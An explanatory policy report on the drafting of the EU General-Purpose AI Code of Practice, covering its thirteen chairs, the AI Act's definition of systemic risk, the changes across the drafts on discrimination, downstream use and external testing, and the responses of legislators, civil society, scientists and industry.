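# Chairs, civil society and academics in the drafting of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

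## What the Code is for and who wrote it

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that now enforces this part of the Act, appointed them and organised the drafting.

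The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final text on 10 July 2025. The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers, meaning companies that develop a general-purpose AI model and place it on the EU market. The Safety and Security chapter is only for the few companies with the most advanced models, and it sets out which large-scale harms they should look for and what to do about them.

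### The legal task

The Safety and Security chapter exists because of Article 55 of the Act, which gives companies whose models carry "systemic risk" four duties on top of those that bind all providers (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, placing on the market or use. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

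A model is presumed to fall into this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), its notice recruiting drafters and participants, adds that a provider may try to rebut the presumption and that the Commission can designate other models of equivalent capability or impact.

Article 55 does not name particular risks, define an adequate assessment or set how much risk is too much. Article 56 leaves that detail to a code of practice. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* text, the code should cover the type and nature of systemic risks and the measures for assessing and managing them, in proportion to their severity and probability. The drafters' brief also included downstream harm from the start, because the code should take account of how risks "may emerge and materialise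 along the AI value chain", the sequence of firms from the developer of a model to the company that sells a finished product.

EU product law usually leaves this sort of detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, mostly with experts from industry. According to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, legislators took another route because the field was young and few companies had the expertise. The duties would also apply twelve months after the Act came into force, which left far too little time for the standards procedure.

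The Code has less legal force than a standard would. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, but a signatory of the Code is not. The preamble to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) said that adherence would not be "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Act originally let the Commission formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. An amending regulation (Council of the European Union, 2026) removed that power, citing codes' "limited legal effect". According to the European Commission, signatories do get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

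### What counts as a systemic risk

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), a single long sentence in the European Commission's *Article 3*, determined how far the Safety and Security chapter could go. Several of the later disputes depend on the definition's wording.

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models. Read strictly, this condition excludes any harm that a weaker model could cause just as well. It would exclude discriminatory job references, which an old, mediocre model can write, but might cover useful help with building a biological weapon, which may require a frontier model. A looser reading would also include harms that weaker models can cause, provided those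 harms get worse or spread further as models become more capable. The definition does not settle which reading is right.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or society as a whole. If the harm has not yet happened, someone has to decide how far ahead a reasonable provider would look. The Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable" by itself. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only in relation to an AI system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose.

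Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", so a serious fault that stays inside one company's product would not qualify.

Other texts suggest a broader reading. Recital 110 is one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Its examples, in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* copy, range from major accidents and disruption of critical sectors to effects on democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Discriminatory content is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "specific". However, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, so each side in the later argument could cite official text. The European AI Office added to the confusion in its call for drafters by paraphrasing the definition with an "or" that made specificity look like one alternative among several,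 whereas Article 3(65) requires it of every systemic risk.

### Models, systems and harm downstream

The Act distinguishes a model, the trained component that can do many things, from a system, which is what people use, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applications. A firm that builds a system on a model is a downstream provider, even if it also made the model.

Suppose a software firm uses another company's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The model's provider can test whether the model scores otherwise identical CVs differently when the name changes. But whether the tool shuts older applicants out of work also depends on the instructions the software firm wrote, the records it connected, the employers it sold to, and whether recruiters read the rankings critically or simply follow them. The provider made none of those decisions and may not know about them.

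The Act only partly closes this gap. *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to give documentation to firms that want to build on their models, so that those firms understand what the models can and cannot do. It does not require the firms to tell providers what they built. According to *Recital 111*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after it reaches the market, so providers may not fully know their own models either.

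Providers can still see some downstream harm. A company that runs its own chatbot, or sells access through its own interface, can observe much of how people use its model, while one that releases the model for download sees much less. Article 55 also expressly extends the duty to risks from a model's use. The final text is still awkward on this point. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, yet that limit appears under a principle of "contextual" risk assessment.

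### The thirteen drafters

The AI Office split the work among four working groups and announced their five chairs and eight vice-chairs (together, "the chairs") on 30 September 2024. Their posts and fields are listed below as they appeared in the Commission's announcement, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted.

| Working group | Chair or co-chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (human-centric AI, ELLIS Alicante); Alexander Peukert (copyright law, Goethe University Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani (societal impact of general-purpose models, Stanford); Céline Castets-Renard (law of digital technology, Ottawa) |
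| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald (AI for science and medicine, Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (standards for frontier AI, Oxford); Alexander Zacherl (independent systems designer) |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (deep learning, Université de Montréal) | Daniel Privitera (AI policy, KIRA Center, Berlin); Nitarshan Rajkumar (AI research, Cambridge) |
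| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake (technology policy, Stanford; former Member of the European Parliament) | Markus Anderljung (AI regulation and compute governance); Anka Reuel (technical AI governance, Stanford) |

Samwald's group, working group 2, drafted the text on risk assessment. The European AI Office asked it to detail the taxonomy of systemic risks and the methods for assessing them, including model evaluation and adversarial testing. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, was the most famous of the thirteen. His group dealt with the technical measures that a provider takes against those risks. Oliver's side of working group 1 dealt with documentation.

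Under the call, Samwald, Ziosi and Zacherl were to build the taxonomy on a proposal by the AI Office. Their section of the first two drafts also left out the measures on assessment by experts from outside the company, which were in the governance part, the responsibility of Schaake's group. All thirteen signed the opening statements of those drafts, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page credits the final chapter to working groups 2, 3 and 4 together.

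The AI Office made the selection through an open call that closed on 25 August 2024. Academics and other independent experts could volunteer, and the Office chose among them based on their expertise, independence and ability to run a large consultation. Candidates could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality. They had to declare any direct or indirect interests and commit to acting in the public interest. The posts were unpaid. The call said only that the declarations "might be made publicly available", and it set out no procedure for checking them. Past work in industry did not disqualify candidates, since Zacherl had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Anderljung at the consultancy EY.

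According to CSIS, the AI Office at first leaned towards drafting the Code behind closed doors but changed course after public and political pressure. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reported that, before the appointments were announced, three Members of the European Parliament questioned their timing and the international expertise of the people who would lead the drafting. The appointees included people working in Canada, the United States and Britain.

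### What the Commission and member states kept

The chairs wrote the text but did not control everything that would determine its effect. They report in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that the AI Office gave them organisational support and legal advice, and that they met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament during the drafting.

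The AI Office kept for itself the question of who counts as a provider, which bears directly on responsibility for downstream harm, rather than leaving it to the chairs. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), it announced separate guidance on this, including how far the rules apply to a firm that modifies or fine-tunes someone else's model. The guidelines came out on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code.

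The AI Office and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, were responsible for judging the finished Code, rather than the chairs. They published their assessment of its adequacy on 1 August 2025, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament. If the Code had not been ready by 2 August or had been found inadequate, Article 56 would have allowed the Commission to write binding common rules itself. The chairs also could not oblige any company to sign the Code.

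### The calendar and the consultation

Article 56 required a finished code by 2 May 2025. The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024, and participants could comment in writing until 28 November. The second draft followed on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January 2025, and the third on 11 March, with comments due by 30 March. The final version came out on 10 July, more than two months after the deadline and 23 days before providers' duties began on 2 August.

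The Commission's powers to enforce those duties took effect on 2 August 2026. They include demanding access to a model, fining a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and having a model withdrawn, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts a year later.

Wording that survived from the first draft in November to the second in December is weak evidence that the chairs decided to keep it. The second draft came out only three weeks after comments on the first closed, and the chairs warned in the European Commission document that they might not have got to the passages they left unchanged. The final text is better evidence of what they decided, because they had more than three months after the last round of written comments to settle it.

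The consultation was large for a technical document. An initial public call for views drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew another 354. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off meeting of the plenary, the body of all registered participants, on 30 September 2024. The Commission later cited more than 1,000 stakeholders, while Marcelin and Apraxine put first-round participation at nearly 1,400.

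By CSIS's count, individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of the participants at the kick-off, other industry 21% and model providers 4%. If those categories do not overlap, civil-society groups, rightsholders and everyone else made up less than a tenth. The admission rules may partly explain this. A civil-society organisation had to show that it had a presence in the EU, had a legitimate interest and represented an affected group, whereas an academic needed only relevant expertise and could join from anywhere in the world. Model providers were few in the plenary, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round.

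## What the chairs asked providers to assess, draft by draft

The three drafts and the final Safety and Security chapter differ mainly in which risks every provider must assess, how far it must consider products that others build on its model, and when outsiders must check its work. The largest changes came between the second draft, in December 2024, and the third, in March 2025.

| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Final text |
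|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed risks | Six, including discrimination | Five, including discrimination | Four, without discrimination | The same four |
| Other risks | Optional | Mandatory to consider in one passage, optional in another | Mandatory if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Provider follows a set process to look for them |
| Downstream use | Test the model in systems like those it will foreseeably be part of | The same aim; providers with no products of their own make licensees test | Take account of foreseeable integrations | Take account of foreseeable integrations |
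| External assessment before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if the model may add new risk or the provider lacks expertise | For every identified risk, unless the model is as safe as an existing one | Required, with similar exemptions |

### The listed risks

The European Commission's first draft named six risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model had to assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The single line on discrimination covered only illegal discrimination and did not define "large-scale". The chairs had not yet decided how to choose risks. They asked participants for criteria, and for views on how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

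The European Commission's second draft listed five risks for providers to assess. It made automated research an example under a broader heading, loss of human oversight, and described discrimination more fully. The chairs linked discrimination to a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies as opposed to its abilities. One of their examples was a model that passes illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products built by other firms. They excluded intentional misuse, such as an employer instructing a model to reject women.

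This draft also included the criteria for selecting the risks on its list. Some repeated the Act's definition of systemic risk, and others concerned the nature of the harm, for instance whether it could spread quickly or would be hard to reverse. The remaining, practical criteria were that major international frameworks should recognise the risk, existing work should show that at least parts of it are measurable, and the risk should be able to be "meaningfully assessed at the level of model providers".

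This last criterion dealt with unforeseeable uses, since no provider can list every product that other firms will build on its model. The chairs asked whether a provider could learn something useful about a risk from its own position, using methods that exist or that someone could reasonably develop. They added that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not reduce it. On that view, a provider could not refuse to test for a harm merely because only a downstream firm could prevent it. Discrimination stayed on the list under this criterion, so the chairs evidently thought in December 2024 that providers could test for it.

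The practical criteria favour risks that researchers already know how to measure, and it would be hard for a new kind of harm to meet them. In a note in the draft, the AI Office said that the definition of systemic risk also binds companies that do not sign the Code, and suggested that the criteria and the list might belong in its own guidelines.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cut the mandatory list of risks to cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wrote in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the selected risks included neither discrimination nor privacy.

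In that draft's note on risk identification, the chairs wrote that they wanted to give providers guidance while keeping the process "practical and feasible". Their joint statement on the final chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also suggests a legal reason. In it, they described the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the Act's definition and asked the Commission to state that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier. Discrimination fits this strict reading of "specific" badly, but the statement does not mention discrimination, so the connection is an inference.

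### Risks outside the list

The first draft allowed signatories to identify further risks, such as major accidents or large-scale surveillance. The second draft was inconsistent about whether signatories had to consider additional risks. Measure 3.3 committed them to consider a set of such risks, including privacy infringements and harm from model malfunction or bias, but Commitment 7, which described the actual procedure, only invited them to draw on that set. The draft was also inconsistent about the selection criteria, which Commitment 7 committed signatories to use and Measure 3.1 only encouraged them to use. These inconsistencies were probably oversights rather than compromises, since the chairs had warned in their opening statement that they had not had time to make all the parts fit together.

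Under the third draft, a provider had to assess a risk outside the list if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities and the provider could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it. In deciding, the provider was to consider, as appropriate, research, similar models and the views of groups likely to be affected. This was firmer than an invitation, but it covered fewer risks. Providers also had less to do once they had found such a risk, because only the listed risks needed measurable risk tiers, the levels at which a provider must judge whether a danger is still acceptable. The chairs explained that tiers might not suit other risks.

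The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires every signatory to assess the four listed risks. Each signatory must also list other risks that could stem from its model, examine their nature and sources, and decide which are systemic. This search starts from the broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes as covering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society.

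The provider itself makes the final decision in this process, and may conclude after a genuine search that only the four listed risks apply. The Code therefore requires providers to look for risks such as discrimination and privacy harm, but not to classify any of them as systemic.

The drafts also covered risks that nobody had yet identified. The first draft called for "significant amounts" of exploratory work, such as open-ended attempts by outside experts and civil society to provoke unexpected behaviour. The second proposed that larger companies spend 10% of their research staff's hours on exploratory safety research. In the third, the chairs removed the percentage and required exploratory work only where it was necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk effectively.

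### Products that other firms build

In Measure 10.5 of the first draft, the chairs asked providers to test their models in two kinds of system. The first would represent the systems in which the model "reasonably foreseeably will be used". The second would show the model at its most dangerous, for example with tools that extend what it can do. The chairs also asked how a provider could comply if it released its model openly or sold it only to other businesses.

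In the second draft, the chairs required a provider that built no products of its own to enforce licence terms under which its customers tested the model in a system like the one they planned to run. These tests had to be as rigorous as the provider's, allowing for the customers' resources. If a provider could not otherwise learn enough about a model after release, it also had to require licensees to share important evidence about the risks it was investigating. The draft set a target for half of all licensees to report usable evidence on the most serious risks.

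This was the strongest rule on downstream use in any draft. It would have given providers information that the Act does not oblige downstream firms to send them. It would also have imposed testing on firms that had not signed the Code and might have had little expertise.

The third draft no longer required providers to collect information through licences. The chairs said they wanted to give signatories flexible ways to gather the information they needed. Providers still had to consider foreseeable integrations of the model and test it with their own planned products in mind. A provider without products of its own had to use best efforts to cooperate with downstream firms, but only if it could not otherwise get enough information to assess the risk.

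The final chapter's recitals keep the idea of foreseeability. Assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture and other software into which a model may be integrated. Signatories also recognise that cooperation with licensees and downstream providers "may involve" agreements to share information.

### Assessors from outside the company

The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing" by the AI Office or suitable third parties before a model's release. It did not define "sufficient", and the chairs asked participants when such testing might be unnecessary or even counterproductive.

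According to the explanatory note in the second draft, providers replied that there were few qualified assessors, that the work could be burdensome and that the rule might become a form of official approval before release. Others wanted mandatory testing. The chairs compromised by requiring external assessment of a risk only when the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or when it lacked the expertise or information to do the work itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment and explain why. Providers could also reject an assessor's recommendations if they recorded the disagreement.

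The third draft reversed the default by requiring outsiders, from 2 November 2025, to assess every systemic risk that a provider had identified, unless the model was exempt. It exempted versions derived from a model that had already passed the process, and any model "similarly safe as or safer than" one already on the market.

A new model counted as similarly safe to an earlier one only if the earlier model had no known material flaws and the provider knew enough about its design and safeguards. The chairs assumed that providers had this knowledge of their own models and of fully open-source ones, but a competitor's closed model would rarely qualify. The new model also could not score higher on the relevant tests, accept new kinds of input or create new risk scenarios. A cheaper version of last year's model might therefore avoid external assessment, but a model that advanced the state of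 the art should not.

If a provider could not find an assessor, it had to count the missing assessment as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Samwald and colleagues kept both exemptions in Appendix 3.5 of the final text, which lets a provider skip external evaluation if its model is similarly safe or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

External assessment covers only the risks that a provider has identified, so when the chairs took discrimination off the list, they also removed the guarantee that an outsider would assess it.

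### Numerical targets and matching reports

The second draft contained dozens of other proposed numerical targets. For the highest level of risk, for instance, 80% of a provider's evaluations were to be state of the art, and other researchers were to have reproduced half of them. The chairs called the targets preliminary. They removed all of them from the third draft, and according to the drafting plan at the start of that draft, participants should not expect any in the final Code. Their most frequent reason was "specification gaming", where a company meets the number without achieving its purpose. They also found that a target for engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many providers.

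Under Measure 13.8 of the first draft, any safety report that a provider sent to the AI Office had to be the one it used for its own decisions. The chairs removed this rule in the second draft after some respondents called it onerous and warned that it could harm internal decision-making. For example, legal departments might insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The second draft instead required providers to include their reasons for releasing a model. This gives the AI Office the main argument for release but no direct assurance that managers saw the same evidence.

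### Documentation for downstream firms

The chairs' second way to deal with downstream harm was to require providers to give other firms the information they needed to prevent it. Oliver's side of working group 1 wrote these rules, which cover every provider except those of some open-source models.

The first two drafts included a table of what a provider had to record and who should receive it. Downstream firms would get the model's intended and prohibited tasks, the high-risk systems it could be part of, its acceptable use policy, an explanation of how to integrate it and a general description of the training data. The provider's test results and its methods for dealing with bias in the data would go only to the AI Office and national authorities, on request. A firm building a sensitive product would therefore not automatically get the information most useful for judging whether the model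 was biased.

Oliver and Bommasani, who signed the third draft's introduction to this section, turned the table into a standard form. Providers had to give downstream firms the part of the form meant for them without waiting for a request from the authorities. The draft also added a more general duty to supply anything else those firms needed to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, subject to protection for trade secrets. A downstream firm could cite this duty to ask for bias results, although a provider might refuse on grounds of confidentiality. The final Transparency chapter kept the form.

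### A hiring tool under the four texts

In a version of the earlier example, a recruitment firm that serves hundreds of employers builds a hiring tool on another company's model. The model carries systemic risk, and the tool unlawfully rejects applicants over fifty.

Under the first draft, a model's provider had to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination and test the model in systems like those it would foreseeably be part of. Recruitment is an easy use to foresee, because the Act classes it as high-risk. A reasonable test would use a realistic screening set-up to compare how the model treats CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. Independent experts also had to test the model before release, but the draft did not require them to examine every listed risk.

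The second draft's examples of discrimination included high-stakes automated decisions about large numbers of people, which describes this case almost exactly. But whether anyone had to test the model in a hiring system depended on the provider's business. A provider that only licensed its model had to make the recruitment firm test it in that system. If the provider also ran its own chatbot, as many large developers do, it still had to match its tests to the model's expected uses, but nobody had to test a system like the recruitment firm's.

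The provider was also unlikely to learn of the rejections later through its incident reports. Under the second draft, signatories were to concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, such as deaths, disrupted infrastructure and property damage. The draft left out breaches of fundamental-rights law, which the Act also counts as serious incidents.

Under the third draft, the provider first had to decide whether to assess discrimination at all. The harm was foreseeable, but a much weaker model could also unlawfully reject older applicants, so the provider could conclude that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities and not assess it further. To conclude otherwise, it would have to argue that the model's advanced abilities made the harm worse, perhaps because employers would trust a highly capable model with the whole hiring decision. It would then have to work out how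 the harm could arise, test for it and, unless an exemption applied, bring in external assessors.

The final text requires the provider to consider the risk of discrimination, because non-discrimination is a fundamental right and risks to fundamental rights are among the types it must examine. The provider may still decide, for the same reason as before, that the risk is not systemic, in which case the Safety and Security chapter doesn't require it to test further for discrimination. The recruitment firm would still have the model's documentation and its own duties under the Act. A national authority investigating the tool could ask the AI Office to obtain the parts of the documentation that the firm had never seen.

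## The case for stronger duties, and the replies

Critics objected most to the third draft, of March 2025, which let each provider decide whether to assess the risk of discrimination. They fell into two camps, both opposed to the companies that wanted a lighter Code. Digital-rights groups, children's groups and the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wanted every provider to assess harms to fundamental rights and to children. A group of prominent scientists was more worried that companies were testing their own models, and wanted outsiders to do it. Meeting one demand would not have met the other, because outside assessors examine only the risks that a provider has identified, and requiring companies to assess more risks would still have left them to judge their own work.

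### Three letters, March to June 2025

The negotiators' letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, became public on 25 March 2025. Seven of its eight signatories had negotiated for the European Parliament, including the lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, and members of the centre-right, liberal and green groups. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. Some accounts give the number as seven because Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* counted only the parliamentarians. The signatories complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was now "suddenly entirely voluntary", and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary. She did not reject it, and the final text lists the same four risks.

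The phrase "entirely voluntary" overstated the change, because providers still had a duty to assess some unlisted risks. CDT had described the problem more precisely a week earlier, arguing that limiting this duty to risks specific to high-impact capabilities discouraged providers from looking at rights harms at all.

A few days after the negotiators wrote to Virkkunen, sixteen organisations and individuals sent her a joint letter, *Civil society’s urgent warning* (5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute and others, 2025). They asked her to add three things to the list: risks to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made without consent. None of the three was added. The signatories also warned that providers could refuse to give downstream firms information about any risk they had chosen not to assess.

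The scientists sent their letter to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen on 25 June 2025, two weeks before the final text came out. More than 40 people signed it, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, they wrote that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing". They asked for mandatory third-party testing and for an AI Office safety unit of 100 staff. They got much of what they wanted on testing, since the final text requires external evaluation with exemptions, but they did not get the staffing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people a year later.

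The two camps overlapped. According to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, the June letter also criticised the March draft for making rights assessments optional. In ALLAI's *AI Experts urge Von der Leyen to Resist Attacks on GPAI Code*, Catelijne Muller, one of the signatories, explained her support partly by pointing out that discrimination is illegal whether a person or a machine does it.

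Other critics had different objections. Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models, objected in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while weakening transparency. Twelve European digital-industry associations said in their own open letter that the draft was an encouraging but insufficient step and that its reporting duties were still too cumbersome (Agence Europe, *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*).

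### Do rights harms fit the definition?

The negotiators argued that the chairs had confused which models the strict rules cover with which risks their providers must assess. Coverage under the Act depends on a model's capabilities or its reach. On the negotiators' reading, the provider of a covered model must then assess every systemic risk the model poses, including those to fundamental rights, whether or not an advanced capability causes it. They compared the Act to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which a platform's size triggers a duty to assess a broad range of harms. They also argued that a code of practice could not narrow the Act's essential rules, citing case law that reserves such rules to the legislature.

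The main obstacle to this reading is the text of Article 3(65). The negotiators quoted the part of the definition that mentions fundamental rights but not the part that requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. That condition describes the risk, not the model, so it is hard to read it only as a test of which models belong to the class. The negotiators' account is good evidence of what they meant, but a court would start from the words they adopted.

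Other parts of the Act support the critics more strongly. CDT pointed to Article 41, which lets the Commission write its own rules where technical standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. CDT argued that it would be strange if neglecting those rights were grounds for rejecting a standard but not a code. It also noted that the serious incidents providers must report include breaches of fundamental-rights law. These provisions make the strict reading harder to defend, though the word "specific" still supports it.

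CDT also argued that discrimination can meet the condition. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against it. This supports the critics' case because it describes a harm that grows with capability. But it does not show that weaker models are free of the same prejudice, so it helps only on the looser reading of the definition.

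The European Commission's recent language is closer to the critics' position than to the Code's list. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes "threats to fundamental rights", along with the four listed risks, among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. A public notice does not settle the law, but the Commission enforces these rules, and a provider that had ignored rights risks altogether would have difficulty reconciling that with the notice.

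### Can a provider assess harm that happens downstream?

Microsoft made the most detailed case that it often cannot. Its two papers do not name their author, but the German parliament's lobby register lists both under Microsoft Deutschland GmbH (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens*, 2025). The company sent them to the economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025.

In the February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft asked the chairs to limit the Code to what a provider can do at the model level. The Act already has separate rules for high-risk systems, and Microsoft wanted the two sets of checks to work together without duplicating each other. It added that monitoring customers' use of a model could invade privacy and conflict with the requirements of heavily regulated clients. In its view, a provider should investigate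 reports from the firms that build and run systems, and act on them where appropriate.

This objection is serious because a hospital or a bank may have good reason not to let its model supplier watch what it does. The internet-industry association eco, which has about 1,000 member companies, made the similar point that no provider can foresee every use of its model in its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It praised the draft for concentrating on high-impact capabilities.

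However, Microsoft and eco used the same argument against harmful manipulation, which the chairs kept on the list. In April, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the chairs to remove it because it depends heavily on how a finished product works and is especially hard to measure in a model alone. eco also wanted manipulation dealt with at the system level. Dependence on context therefore cannot be the whole reason the chairs dropped discrimination, which depends on context in much the same way.

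The civil-society groups replied that harms to people's rights begin in the model. *Civil society's urgent warning* links these harms to how developers train and fine-tune the model. It also says that MLCommons, an engineering consortium, had already produced a taxonomy of hazards for general-purpose models. In the hiring example, the provider's own test for age bias would be incomplete, but it would reveal a fault that every firm building on the model inherits.

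The downstream firm may also be unable to fix the fault. CDT noted that the maker of a high-risk system must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information. If the bias sits in the underlying model, the firm could argue that this duty does not cover it. On that interpretation, neither company would have to address the bias.

The chairs replied in the third draft, as quoted by CDT, that such risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT examined the laws they named. The risk assessments in the Digital Services Act bind only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies, requires no rights assessment. Data-protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide which ones case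 by case. CDT argues persuasively that these laws leave gaps, although the gap is smaller for a high-risk system such as a hiring tool than for a product outside that category.

The chairs had also said they wanted to build on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories of the joint letter replied that existing practice was a poor guide to what the law requires. They said that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias.

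Child sexual abuse material is the hardest case for the industry side, because a model can produce an illegal image without any downstream product. Microsoft's April paper even uses such material as its example of unsuitable training data that a provider can identify at model level. The argument for leaving it off the list must rest on the word "specific", since weaker models can make these images too. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that EU legislators have since amended the Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, but it applies to systems, so it does not by itself add anything to the risk assessment that the Code requires for models.

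### Who should test the models?

Industry had the stronger legal argument on external assessment. Article 55 does not say who must evaluate a model, and Microsoft and eco cited Recital 114, which allows internal or external testing. CCIA Europe (2024), the European arm of a technology trade association, said legislators had considered mandatory third-party assessment during the negotiations and explicitly rejected it. Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, another internet lobby group, told Euronews (2025) that the third draft still required third-party assessment, although the Act does not.

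CCIA Europe warned that the Code could become "an undemocratic vehicle" for overturning the legislative process. Three months later, the negotiators used almost the same argument to demand more from providers. Each side had a point about the part of the text it disliked. But a company that does not want outside testers can decline to sign the Code and prove compliance another way. The chairs could therefore recommend a stricter method than the Act's minimum without changing the law, even if companies felt pressure to accept it.

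Industry's practical objections were about capacity and secrecy. Microsoft wrote in April that few outside experts can assess systemic risks in models, that the science is young, and that nobody has yet established how to tell whether an external test is valid. eco feared for trade secrets and model security, and argued that providers have the expertise to test internally and an interest in reducing risk. In February, Microsoft had also objected to giving evaluators computing budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access. It preferred to let companies use other methods as well, such as bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws.

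The shortage of assessors is a good reason for an exemption, which the final text contains. It is a weaker reason for making all external assessment optional, because steady demand would probably draw more people into the field. As for eco's point about self-interest, a company also has an interest in releasing its model before a competitor does, and the June signatories believed that large providers were already testing less.

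Microsoft's counter-proposal would have left very little external testing. The Code would have encouraged outside assessment before release only if the model posed more risk than existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess that risk, and the provider could find a qualified assessor. Under the second draft, either of the first two conditions could have made outside assessment compulsory. A large laboratory with a good safety team would never meet the second condition, however dangerous its model, so frontier companies would in practice have kept testing their own models.

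### Reactions to the final text

By July 2025 many critics were defending the Code against attempts to weaken or delay it. Benifei and his fellow MEP Michael McNamara welcomed the final text, even though it had not restored discrimination to the list. The human-rights group WITNESS gave a mixed verdict. The text did give the negotiators a requirement that providers follow a set process to look for risks to fundamental rights. The alternative that summer may also have been no Code at all. Muller said lobbyists were making a last push to water it down or derail it.

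Companies were divided. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) complained on the day of publication that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, was more positive. Its policy director, Hadrien Valembois, is quoted in Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) welcoming extra flexibility and "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act", which Microsoft had asked for in both papers.

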